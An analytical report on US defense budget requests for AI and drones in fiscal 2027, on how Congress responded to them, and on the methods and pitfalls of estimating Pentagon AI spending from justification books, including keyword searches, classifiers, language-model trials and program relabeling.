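The Department of War requested a total of $102.5 billion in mandatory money for Drone Dominance, Sovereign AI Infrastructure, AI-enabled deterrence and the pace-setting projects. That was 29 percent of the $350 billion it sought through reconciliation. If Congress passed only an ordinary appropriations act and granted the discretionary request in full, DAWG would receive about $1.0 billion instead of $54.6 billion, and the AI and command-and-control total would fall from $58.5 billion to at most $12.5 billion.

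In April, an analyst had some reason to take the mandatory request seriously, because Congress had included large sums for defense in the 2025 reconciliation law. But the request depended on Congress passing a second reconciliation law, and the lawmakers who write the regular defense bills soon expressed doubts.

### Doubts in June, a stopgap in September

*'A terrible risk'* (Novelly, 2026) reported on June 10 that Senate appropriators saw dim prospects for another defense reconciliation bill. The White House was relying on such a bill to fund drones and AI as well as shipbuilding, munitions and the Golden Dome missile shield, so these programs would compete for any money Congress moved into the regular budget.

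House appropriators released their own $1 trillion defense bill at about the same time (Insinna, 2026, *House appropriators release $1 trillion defense bill for FY27*). That total is close to the Pentagon's discretionary request and far below the $1.45 trillion that included mandatory money. The Congressional Research Service found that, for a selection of major weapon systems, the House committee proposed $3.2 billion less than the discretionary request. The committee thus had little room to absorb the mandatory request.

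The impasse continued through the summer. In July, senators warned that Golden Dome might not get enough money (Novelly, 2026, *At Europe's largest airshow, US lawmakers sound alarm over Pentagon-budget gridlock*). By August, three of the four House and Senate defense committees had marked up the Pentagon's proposal (McDougall, 2026, *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget*).

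Congress then postponed the decision by passing a stopgap law on September 1 that froze Pentagon spending levels through December 11 (Hadley, 2026, *Congress Passes Short-Term Funding, Putting DOD's $1.5T Budget on Hold*).

A freeze affects new programs most. At its 2026 rate, DAWG would have about $45 million for the 72 days from October 1 to December 11. Sovereign AI Infrastructure had no earlier funding in its named procurement line, and stopgap laws generally forbid new programs. The White House could ask for exceptions, and it did so in November for Golden Dome and a new battleship, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of a Breaking Defense report. The digest mentions no such request for drones or AI.

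### The Senate bill in November

Senate appropriators released their bill in November. Lawrence (2026), in *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*, reported that the Republican-led committee objected to relying on reconciliation because it thought this "threatens" the missile shield's success.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* gives three main reasons. First, companies won't invest in research and production capacity on the basis of one-time payments. Second, stopgap laws extend regular appropriations but not programs funded through reconciliation. Third, almost a year after Congress passed the 2025 reconciliation law, the Pentagon had obligated only half of the law's money.

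The first two objections apply directly to AI infrastructure, because data centers need electricity, staff and replacement chips long after the initial purchase. The third is weaker. Hurst had praised mandatory money for giving the Pentagon more time to obligate it, so slow obligation may be partly by design. The delay still matters for measurement, because money from a successful reconciliation request may take years to turn into contracts.

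The Senate Appropriations Committee moved nearly $69 billion from the mandatory request into the regular bill. Its summary, *Defense, 2027*, lists "additional discretionary funding of $3 billion" for DAWG as part of that amount. The committee doesn't state DAWG's total, but if the $3 billion comes on top of the $1.0 billion in the base request, DAWG would get about $4 billion.

The $4 billion for DAWG in the Senate bill is 93 percent less than the Pentagon requested, but nearly 18 times what the office received in 2026. Whether the bill counts as a cut or an expansion therefore depends on whether it is compared with the request or with the previous year.

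The Senate committee also gave $2 billion to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates defenses against drones. The committee's total for drones and counter-drone systems is $6.2 billion, and it spread the additional money across the armed services, which will make DAWG's share harder to follow. The committee's summary also misnames DAWG as the "Defense Autonomous *Working* Group", so a search for the correct name would miss the passage.

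Judging by the committee's stated priorities, the AI infrastructure request fared worse. The summary opens with a list of priorities ranging from munitions and drones to shipbuilding and readiness, and the explanatory statement has a similar list. Neither list includes AI or computing infrastructure.

The bill also leaves little room for the $46.0 billion for Sovereign AI Infrastructure. The committee provided $40.6 billion for new multiyear munitions contracts, $9.4 billion for Golden Dome, $5.7 billion for the F-35 fighter and $3 billion for DAWG. If all of this came from the $69 billion transfer, only about $10 billion was left for everything else the Pentagon had requested as mandatory funding. That could have covered at most a little under a quarter of the $46.0 billion.

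The Senate Appropriations Committee could hardly find the rest by enlarging the bill. It recommended $1,072.7 billion, $25 million less than the request for the same programs. It also reports adding $92 billion above the discretionary request for its priorities, so it must have cut or deferred a similar amount elsewhere. Its RDT&E total of $203 billion is below the discretionary request of $218.8 billion, and far below the $343.7 billion the Pentagon wanted including mandatory money.

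### Out of time

Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defense appropriations subcommittee, said in late November that Congress was "out of time" for reconciliation. He expected the final defense total to be closer to $1 trillion (Beinart, 2026, *Coons*).

Coons's remark alone would be weak evidence, because his party opposed the White House's plan. But the Republican-led committee had already started moving the most urgent items out of the mandatory request, and by December Pentagon officials were also discussing much smaller sums. *BGOV Budget* (Cohen, 2026), a Bloomberg Government newsletter, reported on December 7 that President Trump was still asking for a $1.5 trillion defense budget, while officials at the same California conference hoped for a smaller increase in the next stopgap to replace munitions. Hurst estimated the need at $45 billion, which is close to the price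 of Sovereign AI Infrastructure but would be spent on missiles.

Negotiators had reached no deal by the end of that weekend. On December 8, the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open* (2026) announced another stopgap. The measure would provide full-year funding only for the legislative branch, military construction and veterans' programs. The Pentagon's research, procurement and operating accounts would remain on temporary funding.

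The table shows where the request stood on December 8, in billions of dollars. The Senate column gives the committee's recommendation, which the full Congress had not adopted.

| Item | Discretionary request | Mandatory request | Senate committee | Enacted for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAWG | 1.0 | 53.6 | 3.0 "additional", so perhaps 4.0 in all | Stopgap only |
| Sovereign AI Infrastructure | None identified | 46.0 | Not a listed priority | None |
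| AI-enabled deterrence | None identified | 2.4 | Not a listed priority | None |
| AI pace-setting projects | None identified | 0.5 | Not a listed priority | None |
| All RDT&E | 218.8 | 124.9 | 203 | Stopgap only |
| Whole department | 1,100 | 350 | 1,073, without military construction | Stopgap only |

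## Estimates made by searching the budget text

The Pentagon gives AI totals without listing the programs they include, so outsiders who want a figure they can check have to build it from the justification books. Because the books run to thousands of pages, analysts search the descriptions for AI terms, or train software to recognize AI programs, and add up the money in the matching entries. The two most informative studies date from 2020, and a much larger commercial count dates from 2024. Their dollar figures are out of date, but they differ because of choices that anyone repeating the exercise would still have to make.

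### One keyword search, three totals

*U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* (Konaev, Chahal and colleagues, 2020), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is the most detailed study. It uses the fiscal 2020 research budget books of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research. It covers only science and technology, the first three budget activities.

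The researchers split the books into 143 program elements, 674 projects and 2,312 "components", their term for smaller efforts within a project. At each level, they searched the descriptions for about a hundred AI terms, including "machine learning", "computer vision", "image processing" and "information retrieval". They tagged 13 program elements, 62 projects and 287 components as related to AI.

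They then added up the money in three ways. The component estimate is the cost of the tagged components, and the program element estimate is the full cost of the tagged program elements. The maximum estimate starts with the tagged program elements, then adds tagged projects from untagged elements and tagged components from untagged projects. The table shows the results for fiscal 2018 to 2020 combined, in millions of dollars.

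| Organization | By program element | By component | Difference | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA | 3,110 | 1,586 | +1,524 | 4,200 |
| Navy | 1,417 | 2,465 | −1,048 | 3,655 |
| Army | 896 | 1,194 | −298 | 2,227 |
| Air Force | 481 | 642 | −161 | 1,482 |
| Total | 5,904 | 5,887 | +17 | 11,564 |

The component and program element totals differ by only $17 million, but this is a coincidence and not strong confirmation of either total. The program element figure is $1.5 billion higher for DARPA and $1.5 billion lower for the three services combined, so the differences nearly cancel.

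The search tagged only one Navy program element, Defense Research Sciences, which cost $1,417 million over the three years. Its tagged components came to $846 million, so counting the whole element adds $571 million that the component search did not tag. The program element count also missed $1,619 million in other tagged Navy components, because the program elements containing them had no AI term in their own descriptions.

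The two estimates for the Air Force have no money in common. The $481 million estimate consists entirely of University Research Initiatives, the only Air Force program element tagged, whose description lists AI among research topics that also include nanotechnology and sensor networks. None of that element's six components contained an AI term, so the $642 million estimate from the component search consists entirely of work in other program elements.

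The choice of level also changes the apparent purpose of the spending. Basic research makes up 53 percent of the program element total but only 29 percent of the component total. Advanced technology development gets $201 million in the program element total and $1,281 million in the component total. Konaev and colleagues concluded that the Pentagon was probably investing much less in basic AI research than the program element figures suggested, and the component data support that conclusion.

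Components are the better unit, but they have problems too. Some projects don't list costs by component, which lowers the estimate. A component apparently counts in full if its description contains a listed term, which raises the estimate. Analysts also can't use components to project future spending, because component costs covered only 2018 to 2020, while program elements and projects had planned figures through 2024.

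The "maximum" is not a true upper limit either. It includes much work unrelated to AI but leaves out any AI work that an official described without using a listed term. It also covers only the first three budget activities, while most of the Pentagon's research money goes to the later ones. The researchers said they were "moderately confident" in their estimates and advised readers to treat them mainly as a sign of priorities.

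One of the study's main findings depends partly on the wording of its search lists. A second search, for autonomy, tagged 789 components, including 198 of the 287 AI components. The researchers inferred that AI research unrelated to autonomy received a fairly small share of the money. But the AI list includes "autonomous system", "autonomous vehicle" and "autonomous navigation", and the autonomy list includes "autonomous", so any entry with one of those phrases is counted in both groups. The autonomy list also includes "algorithm", a word that would be hard to avoid when describing machine learning. AI and autonomy research may well overlap, but the lists would produce a good part of the measured overlap even if they didn't.

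The researchers did not count spending on AI safety and security because words such as "robust", "resilient" and "security" are so common in military writing that a search would return mostly irrelevant programs. They did count the word "trust", which appeared in 11 of the 287 AI components. From a close reading, they judged that most of the AI and autonomy programs did not mention safety features, but they did not estimate the gap in dollars.

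### A classifier trained on 1,200 programs

A keyword search gives every listed term equal weight. Peltier (2020), in *Put Your Money Where Your Strategy Is*, tried to learn from examples which words matter. Peltier extracted more than 10,000 program descriptions from the fiscal 2020 and 2021 research books and sorted 1,200 of them by hand into categories that included AI, autonomy, hypersonic weapons, quantum technology and "non-emerging" work. These "programs" must be much smaller than program elements, since CSET found only 143 elements in the part of the budget it examined.

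The software turned each description into a list of word scores. A word scored high if it appeared often in that description but rarely in others, so "hypersonic" scored far higher than "system". Peltier trained three kinds of model on part of the hand-sorted set and tested them on another part. The best was a random forest, which combines the results of hundreds of decision trees that each sort a description by checking for particular words. It performed slightly better than one of the other models and clearly better than both the third model and a simple keyword search. Peltier then used the random forest to classify the remaining programs.

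The model put $1.98 billion in the AI category for fiscal 2021, while the Pentagon had reported $841 million. Peltier concluded that the model produced some false positives. That is very likely, but the Pentagon's figure can't be used to determine how many, because a JAIC official later said the figure did not cover all AI investment.

The other categories offer a rough check on the method. For hypersonic weapons, the model found $3.36 billion and the Pentagon reported $3.2 billion, a difference of 5 percent. For autonomy, the model found $2.8 billion and the Pentagon reported $1.7 billion. Hypersonic programs are distinct and have their own vocabulary, so both officials and software can easily identify them. AI and autonomy are harder to separate from the systems that contain them, which probably explains the larger gaps better than any weakness in random forests.

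Peltier's trend for AI is uncertain because some of the growth may come from reclassified programs. The model's AI total rose 46 percent in one year, from $1.36 billion to $1.98 billion, while its autonomy total fell from $3.5 billion to $2.8 billion. The combined total barely changed, going from $4.9 billion to $4.8 billion. Each program could belong to only one category, so if officials rewrote the description of a self-driving vehicle to say more about machine learning, the model could move the whole program from autonomy to AI with no change in the budget. Peltier did not test for this, so the size of the effect is unknown.

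Assigning each program to only one category causes other errors. One program funded work on electronic warfare, autonomy, cyber, advanced materials, quantum technology and several other subjects. The model classified all $54.5 million of it as quantum research, so the autonomy total left out any of the program's funding for autonomy.

Several estimates exist for fiscal 2020. Cornillie's Bloomberg Government article, *Finding Artificial Intelligence Money in the Fiscal 2020 Budget*, gives a figure for the whole federal government. Konaev and colleagues report both the official figure and the CSET estimates.

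| Estimate for fiscal 2020 | $ billion | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.93 | AI and machine learning through the JAIC and Project Maven |
| Peltier | 1.36 | Research programs that the model classified as mainly AI |
| CSET, by program element | 2.05 | Whole science and technology elements with an AI term |
| CSET, maximum | 4.14 | The same, plus tagged projects and components elsewhere |
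| Bloomberg Government | 4.9 | Unclassified AI research across the federal government |

Peltier searched more of the research budget than CSET did but found less AI money, probably because CSET's search counts programs that mention AI only in passing, and Peltier's usually doesn't. The Pentagon's official figure fell 9 percent from 2020 to 2021, from $927 million to $841 million, while Peltier's rose, though the Pentagon may not have counted the same things in both years.

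### Counting whole programs

A far larger number comes from Deltek, a company that sells market research to government contractors. Deltek's *Examining AI-Related Programs in the FY 2025 Defense RDT&E and Procurement Budget* (2024) counted $20.9 billion in the fiscal 2025 request, of which $19.8 billion was RDT&E. Its figure for fiscal 2024 was almost the same and was more than 11 times the $1.8 billion the Pentagon announced for that year.

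Deltek finds programs by keyword and counts the entire investment even when AI is only part of it, because the budget documents don't divide the money any further. This suits customers such as software companies looking for work, which want to know about every program that might buy AI and can ask later how much of it is AI. But the sum is misleading when quoted as the Pentagon's AI budget, and Deltek cautions that its sums aren't the full AI budget of any part of the department.

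Dollar totals found this way are also unreliable for measuring trends. Deltek's total for 2025 was $2.4 billion below the level enacted for 2023, even though the number of AI-related investments had increased. The drop came from one or two large programs in each part of the Pentagon, including Army missile defense integration and Air Force work on aerospace vehicles. Many of the shrinking programs appear from their titles to have included other technologies, so the cuts may have had nothing to do with AI.

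According to ExecutiveBiz's *Deltek's Alex Rossino*, an earlier Deltek analysis found that the Pentagon's fiscal 2018 request sought about $2.4 billion a year for programs that included AI. The increase from there to $20.9 billion is nearly ninefold. Some of it is surely real growth, but the total would also have risen by a billion dollars if officials had started mentioning AI in the description of an existing billion-dollar program.

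### Correcting a count for its errors

An analyst can correct any of these counts if they know the search's precision and recall. Precision is the share of the tagged money that is for AI, and recall is the share of all AI money that the search tagged.

Suppose a search tags an amount T, of which C is correctly tagged, and the true amount of AI spending is A. Precision is C divided by T, and recall is C divided by A. The correctly tagged amount therefore equals both T × precision and A × recall. Setting the two equal and solving for A gives:

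true spending = tagged spending × precision ÷ recall

Multiplying the search total by precision removes the money that the search tagged by mistake, and dividing by recall adds back the money it missed. A search with many false positives can still give a total that is too low if it misses more money than it wrongly includes. When precision and recall are equal, the total is right even if the list of programs is wrong.

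Peltier published neither rate, so any correction of the $1.98 billion has to assume them. The values below are illustrations.

| Assumed precision | Assumed recall | Corrected AI spending, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| 34% | 80% | 0.84 |
| 50% | 90% | 1.10 |
| 60% | 60% | 1.98 |
| 80% | 60% | 2.64 |

The top row reproduces the Pentagon's official figure of $841 million, which requires precision to be about 42 percent of recall. At that ratio, even a search that missed nothing would have been wrong about more than half the money it tagged. That would be a bad result for a model that beat a keyword search on hand-sorted examples, but it is possible because a few large mistakes can dominate a dollar total.

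The official figure is an imperfect benchmark, however. It omitted some AI work and included at least part of the JAIC's operating budget, which may not have been in the budget books that Peltier searched. An analyst who tuned a classifier until it returned $841 million would be training it to reproduce the Pentagon's choices about what to count.

Both rates also have to be measured in dollars. If a search tags nine real AI programs costing $1 million each and one $91 million radar that has nothing to do with AI, it is right about nine programs out of ten, but only 9 percent of the tagged money is for AI. Most published tests of text classifiers count documents, which can be badly misleading for budget work.

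The same formula covers programs that are only partly AI. If AI accounts for a fifth of a $50 million program, $10 million of the tagged money is correct and $40 million is not. Precision in this sense is probably low for Deltek's count. Its 2024 total would match the official $1.8 billion if about 9 percent of the tagged money were for AI and the search had missed nothing. The documents rarely give AI's share of a program, so no one knows whether 9 percent is realistic.

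Search errors distort trends less than totals. If precision and recall stay the same from year to year, their effects cancel, and the tagged total grows at the same rate as true spending. Analysts sometimes defend a crude search on these grounds, but the defense fails if officials change how they write budget text, because precision and recall can then change too.

The formula also covers only the documents the analyst searched. Recall measured on the unclassified research books can't account for money in other appropriations or in classified programs.

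### Letters that match and words that are missing

Searching budget tables for "AI" can return programs whose titles use those letters for something other than artificial intelligence. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* used "AI" alongside the full phrase to select federal contracts. In the fiscal 2027 mandatory request, the Department of War asked for $575.9 million for a program element called "Acquisition Integration and Interoperability (AI2)", number 0605649D8Z, as part of an effort to modernize how the Pentagon buys things. Some of that money may pay for AI tools, but the title isn't evidence that it will.

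This single false match is larger than the $500 million request for the AI pace-setting projects, whose program element title doesn't mention AI. An analyst who searched titles in the mandatory request could therefore count $576 million that probably isn't for AI, leave out $500 million that is, and still get a total that looks about right.

Requiring "AI" to stand alone as a word would exclude "AI2". A search that ignored capitalization and word boundaries would be far worse, because it would also match "aircraft", "training" and "maintenance". These mistakes are easy to fix once someone reads the matches, which is a good reason to publish the list of matched programs along with the total.

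Missing search terms are harder to notice, because the analyst has no result to check when the search fails to tag a program. CSET's 2020 list does not contain "large language model", the term for the kind of system behind ChatGPT, but few defense officials used that phrase then. The list came from a project on identifying AI in scientific papers, which explains why it includes "Boltzmann machine" and "average link clustering" but not the abbreviation "AI". It also lacks "target recognition". A component on automatic target recognition, a standard military use of AI, would count as autonomy because of the word "automatic", but as AI only if another listed term appeared.

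An aging keyword list distorts trends. Suppose true AI spending doubles from $2 billion to $4 billion, and precision stays at 80 percent. In the first year the list catches 80 percent of AI money, so the search tags $2 billion. Later, officials write about language models and AI agents in terms the list doesn't contain, and recall falls to 60 percent. The search now tags $3 billion, so the analyst reports 50 percent growth when spending has doubled.

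Adding new terms only for recent years creates the opposite error of overstating growth, because the search is more thorough for those years than for earlier ones. Running the expanded list on every year's budget books is fairer. "Large language model" will correctly match almost nothing in the 2018 books. The analyst still has to measure recall separately for each year, because the older books use different terms.

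### Trials with language models

Language models could in principle deal with both problems. A capable model can tell from context that "AI2" is an acquisition program, and it can recognize AI work without a list of approved phrases. The Pentagon has used language software on its own documents for several years, including GAMECHANGER, a search tool that the JAIC built and handed to the comptroller's office. The Intercept (2023) reported that more than 6,000 users had made over 100,000 queries soon after its release, which suggests demand for the tool but doesn't show how accurate it is.

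Researchers at the Stevens Institute of Technology, working for a commission that Congress had set up to review the Pentagon's budget process, tested ChatGPT on the justification books. They wanted to gather everything related to JADC2, the command-and-control plan, from books that organize it by service and program. They were not trying to estimate AI spending, but finding AI in the books is much the same problem.

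In *ChatGPT Budget Justification Book Program Element Summarization*, Buettner, Ramirez-Marquez and Antón (2024) gave GPT-4, with a PDF-reading add-on, a full volume of the Air Force's fiscal 2024 research books. They asked it to find every section containing "JADC2". The response listed about ten sets of pages but left out some that an ordinary text search had already found. It also included two pages with a note that they did not mention JADC2 directly.

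The researchers then asked ChatGPT about pages 167 to 185, which cover the Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System. ChatGPT replied that "JADC2" did not appear on those pages, although the program is the service's main contribution to JADC2 and its mission description uses the term.

Results improved when Buettner and colleagues extracted the 19 pages and submitted them on their own. ChatGPT summarized the program and listed its funding, including $500.6 million for fiscal 2024. But when they asked where the funding figures came from, it gave page 1, and when asked again, page 17. They repeated the session four more times and concluded that answers would vary unless someone tuned the model for this kind of document. An unreliable page reference is a serious flaw for an analyst who has to defend a number, even when the number is right.

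In a companion paper, *Using Natural-Language Processing and Large Language Models to Restructure DoD Comptroller Budget*, Ramirez-Marquez and Buettner (2024) combined the old and new methods. They searched the Army, Navy and Air Force books for "JADC2", used ChatGPT to extract related acronyms from the matching passages, and then searched the books again for those acronyms. This is a sensible way to find terms the analyst didn't think of, but it can also pick up programs that share an acronym with JADC2 and have little else to do with it.

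The team also converted budget tables into a database that users could question in plain English, though the working version held only the Air Force's 2024 research volumes. Some pages contained images instead of text, and converting images to text can introduce errors, so Ramirez-Marquez and Buettner recommended that the services stop putting images in the books. They called the short summaries satisfactory but did not measure how often the system found the right programs or amounts.

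These trials are weak evidence of what current models can do. The add-on that had trouble with a full volume was part of an early version of ChatGPT. Within months, the researchers noted that OpenAI had phased out such add-ons and made long documents easier to analyze. An analyst in 2026 could split the books into entries automatically and have a much stronger model read each one.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have reported precision and recall for identifying AI spending in the justification books. *Generative AI for FFRDCs* (Maiya, 2025) applied language models to the National Defense Authorization Act and to descriptions of federal science grants, using software designed for sensitive government settings. Those texts are similar to the justification books but lack their nested structure of elements, projects and costs. Deltek also doesn't seem to have published a comparable count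 for fiscal 2026 or 2027.

Using a better model would not show what share of an entry's funding goes to AI, either. Even a perfect reading of the entry for the Joint Staff's AI office would provide no basis for deciding how much of the $67.0 million is for AI.

### What a validated estimate would require

A credible estimate would start with a written definition of AI and a rule for programs that are only partly AI. Two people would then independently label the same sample of entries and publish how often they agreed. If they disagreed about a fifth of the entries, that disagreement would limit how certain any software's classification could be. Analysts would also have to test the method on labeled entries they had not used to adjust the keyword list or the instructions to a language model. Otherwise the test would measure how well the method fit the entries used to adjust it.

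The sample has to include entries that the search rejected, because reading only the tagged entries gives precision but not recall, which is much harder to estimate. CSET's search left 2,025 components untagged. If a reader checked 200 of them at random and found four that were really AI, that would suggest the search missed about 40 components, but with so few cases the plausible range is roughly 11 to 102. If 80 percent of the 287 tagged components were correctly tagged, recall could be from 69 to 95 percent. Narrowing that range would take many more hours of reading, though a language model could help by picking out doubtful entries for people to check.

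Even this example counts components instead of dollars. Because a few large programs can make up most of the total, it makes sense for an analyst to read all the largest entries and sample only from the rest. The analyst could then report a range for the corrected total and repeat the measurement for each year in a trend. An analyst using a language model would also need to record the exact version, run it more than once, and require a quotation and page number for each decision so that others could check it.

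Most of the uncertainty in an estimate for fiscal 2027 comes from one entry, the Drone Dominance program element, so careful sampling of the thousands of smaller entries would not remove it. An analyst who counted only the element's collaborative autonomy software would record $4.5 billion, while one who counted the whole element, following Deltek's method, would record $49.1 billion more.

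## Programs relabeled as AI, and AI that goes unlabeled

Any search of the budget books depends on how officials describe each program, and they can change a description even when the program stays the same. An AI total can therefore rise because the Pentagon is doing more AI work or because it labels more of its work as AI. Officials write a new description of each program every year, so comparing descriptions across years can partly show which explanation applies.

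### Four ways an AI total can rise

| What happens | Effect on real AI spending | Signs in the budget books |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon starts new AI work | Rises by the full amount | A new effort with no earlier funding |
| A program office adds AI to an existing system | Rises by the cost of the AI part | New tasks in an old entry, often with no separate amount |
| Officials describe unchanged work as AI | None | New words for the same tasks |
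| The Pentagon moves existing money to a line with AI in its name | None | One line starts from zero while another shrinks |

Only the third case is strictly relabeling. The second can distort a total more if a search counts whole entries, as Deltek's does.

Program managers have an incentive to use AI wording because Congress and Pentagon leaders want to fund AI. In fiscal 2019, Congress cut $15.4 million from a DARPA program element on information technology through general reductions, but added $25.0 million to the same element for "Foundational and Applied Artificial Intelligence". The element ended up with more than DARPA had requested.

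Konaev and colleagues cautioned in their CSET study that, given the interest in AI across the defense community, some managers may have added AI keywords to descriptions of programs where AI is not a substantial part. They did not name any examples.

### A test for relabeling

An analyst can look for relabeling by comparing successive justification books:

1. Follow one program element number through several years. Each book covers three fiscal years, so two successive books describe some of the same years.
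2. Record when AI words first appear, and whether they appear in the title, the mission description or the planned work.
3. Compare the tasks that the two books list for the same fiscal year.
4. Separate the money for continuing efforts from the money for new ones, and compare both with the earlier plan.
5. Check footnotes and explanations of funding changes for transfers, then find the line that the money left.

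A program has probably been relabeled if its description changes but its tasks and funding stay the same, though most real cases are less clear.

### A DARPA project before and after its new title

The $25.0 million went to DARPA element 0602303E. DARPA's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018) lists one of the element's projects, IT-04, as "Language Understanding and Symbiotic Automation". DARPA's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) lists the same project as "Artificial Intelligence and Human-Machine Symbiosis".

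The project's proposed budget also grew when its title changed. In 2018 DARPA planned to spend $90.8 million on the project in fiscal 2020. In 2019 it requested $161.2 million for the same fiscal year, 77 percent more.

| Part of the fiscal 2020 request | $ million |
|---|---|
| Five continuing programs, at their 2019 level | 71.9 |
| Net growth in those five programs | 25.6 |
| Three programs that DARPA lists as starting in 2020 | 63.7 |
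| Total | 161.2 |

More than half of the request was therefore growth, not simply old work under a new name. But a keyword search could still have exaggerated the growth. The project's 2018 description contains none of the AI terms on CSET's list, and the 2019 description contains one, because it repeats the project's new name. A search of project descriptions would have counted nothing from the first book and $161.2 million from the second, although the real increase over 2019 was $89.3 million, leaving aside the money Congress had added.

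The new title was also more accurate than the old one. The largest program in the project in 2020 was "Explainable Artificial Intelligence", which already had that name in 2018. The second largest was about the safety of autonomous systems that use machine learning. Because the old title had hidden AI work, the change made the measured level of AI spending more accurate but the trend less accurate. Searching the smaller efforts inside the project would have reduced the problem, since the descriptions of both programs mention machine learning in both budget books.

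One program, Human-Machine Symbiosis, comes closer to relabeling. It studies how machines can work with people as partners. For fiscal 2019, the earlier book lists a plan to develop "quantitative approaches" for building strong teams of people and semi-autonomous systems. The later book has almost the same sentence for the same year, but with "social Artificial Intelligence (AI) approaches" instead. DARPA may have settled on a method, or someone may have updated the wording. The program's 2019 funding also rose between the two books, from $5.1 million to $8.6 million, and some of its other tasks changed.

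One of the three new programs, KAIROS, was to use AI to recognize patterns in sequences of events. DARPA lists its $15.5 million as "program initiation", but some of the money Congress added in 2019 was already paying for very similar work. Another new program, "Accelerating Artificial Intelligence", was to receive $24.1 million. Its three application areas were vetting people, approving military software and restoring movement and sensation to patients with damaged nervous systems. The medical research may well use AI, but few people would guess from the program's title that it was included.

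The same two books also contain a change in the opposite direction. In the 2018 book, DARPA wrote that HIVE, a program on computer chips for analyzing large networks of data, would draw on "machine learning and artificial intelligence". In the 2019 book, it replaced that phrase with "computational efficiency". HIVE's fiscal 2018 funding is $19.9 million in the 2018 book and $18.0 million in the 2019 book. An analyst would have counted that year's money as AI using the 2018 book but not the 2019 book.

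DARPA's publicity for AI in this period also mixed old and new work. Slides from DARPA (2018) advertise AI Next, a campaign worth more than $2 billion. According to Intelligence Community News' *DARPA announces $2B campaign to develop next wave of AI technologies*, the campaign included "new and existing" research, so the $2 billion does not measure additional spending.

The Department of War's R-1 table shows $353.0 million for element 0602303E in fiscal 2025 and nothing afterward. DARPA's applied research now falls under new elements with titles such as "Warfighting Performance". The R-1 doesn't show how the old elements correspond to the new ones, so an analyst would have to follow each program by name.

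### A new title at the Joint Staff

The Joint Staff's AI office, mentioned earlier, is a simpler case. The Joint Staff's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2024) lists budget element 0305248J as "Joint Staff Office of the Chief Data Officer". The Joint Staff's *Budget Estimates FY 2027* lists the same element with "Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer" in the title.

The new name appeared before the funding. For fiscal 2026, the element still had its old title, but its description already used the new name, according to HigherGov's *Joint Staff Office of the Chief Data Officer (OCDO) Activities*, a summary by a company that sells government budget and contract data. Most of the work described that year involved moving data between military organizations.

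The jump to $67.0 million came a year later, in the 2027 request. Judging by the planned tasks, this is a data program with some added AI work and a new title that makes all of it sound like AI. Without an amount for each task, the test can't separate the effect of the added work from that of the new title.

### From the JAIC to the CDAO

The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) began under the Pentagon's chief information officer in June 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*. The center got its own research line in the fiscal 2020 request, under DISA, the Pentagon's network agency. The line shows zero for 2018 and 2019, and $208.8 million for 2020.

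The Defense Information Systems Agency's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) attributes the entire increase, which a reader could mistake for a new AI program, to a "functional transfer" of the center from the chief information officer. The agency gives no earlier amount, and its plans for 2020 include a new project to find intruders in military networks, so the $208.8 million is probably a mixture of moved and new money. Project Maven's line in *Algorithmic Warfare Cross Functional Team (AWCFT)* also rises from zero, to $221.2 million in 2020, although the project began in 2017.

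In February 2022 the Pentagon merged the center into the CDAO. *Statement for the Record* (Martell, 2024) lists the other parts as the chief data officer's staff, a software team called the Defense Digital Service, and the office behind the Advana data platform. MeriTalk also includes Maven. The merger put a good deal of ordinary data management into an organization with "Artificial Intelligence" in its name, so anyone who counts the CDAO's whole budget as AI also counts that work.

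The CDAO's money has since moved the other way, out of budget lines with AI in their titles. The Pentagon requested $615.2 million for the office's main development line in fiscal 2024 and $371.8 million in 2025, according to HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO)* and its summary for the following year. The table continues with amounts from the R-1, in millions of dollars. It adds the line for the Pentagon's AI pace-setting projects, "Alpha-1 Development Activities", and the line for JADC2 work, which the CDAO also leads, according to HigherGov's *JADC2 Development and Experimentation Activities*.

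| Line | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDAO development line | 330.3 | 14.1 | 11.2 |
| Alpha-1 | 48.5 | 645.9 | 1,469.8 |
| JADC2 | 413.2 | 568.6 | 2,109.9 |
| All three | 792.0 | 1,228.5 | 3,590.9 |

A title search would show funding falling by 97 percent since 2025, even though the three lines together grew about 4.5-fold. The R-1 has no note about a transfer, but the timing suggests that much of the CDAO line's money moved to Alpha-1 in 2026. Grouping the lines removes the effect of moves among them, but an analyst still has to decide how much of JADC2 is AI.

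JADC2 funding is also easy to misread. In 2025 it was split between two rows with the same program element number, $141.6 million under system development and $271.6 million under management support. Only the second row continued in 2026, so an analyst who followed that row alone would report that funding more than doubled that year, when the total rose 38 percent.

### From Replicator to DAWG

Replicator, announced in August 2023, was a plan to field thousands of cheap drones and other uncrewed systems within two years. The Pentagon asked to move $300 million from existing funds to start it, then received $200 million in the fiscal 2024 appropriations and requested $500 million for 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) reports these figures and cites a former official who said that only hundreds of systems had arrived by the deadline.

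The whole Replicator portfolio then moved from the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, to DAWG, a new group under Special Operations Command. The Pentagon confirmed this to The Washington Times (2025) in November. By then it had transferred the resources for Replicator's second phase, which covered defense against small drones, to Joint Interagency Task Force 401.

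Accounts differ on how much of Replicator survived. Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026) describes it as dissolved and absorbed. In Breaking Defense's *‘It’s alive’* (2025), officials say the program continues under a new name, with more interest in larger attack drones. Both accounts fit a program that kept some of its work and changed the rest.

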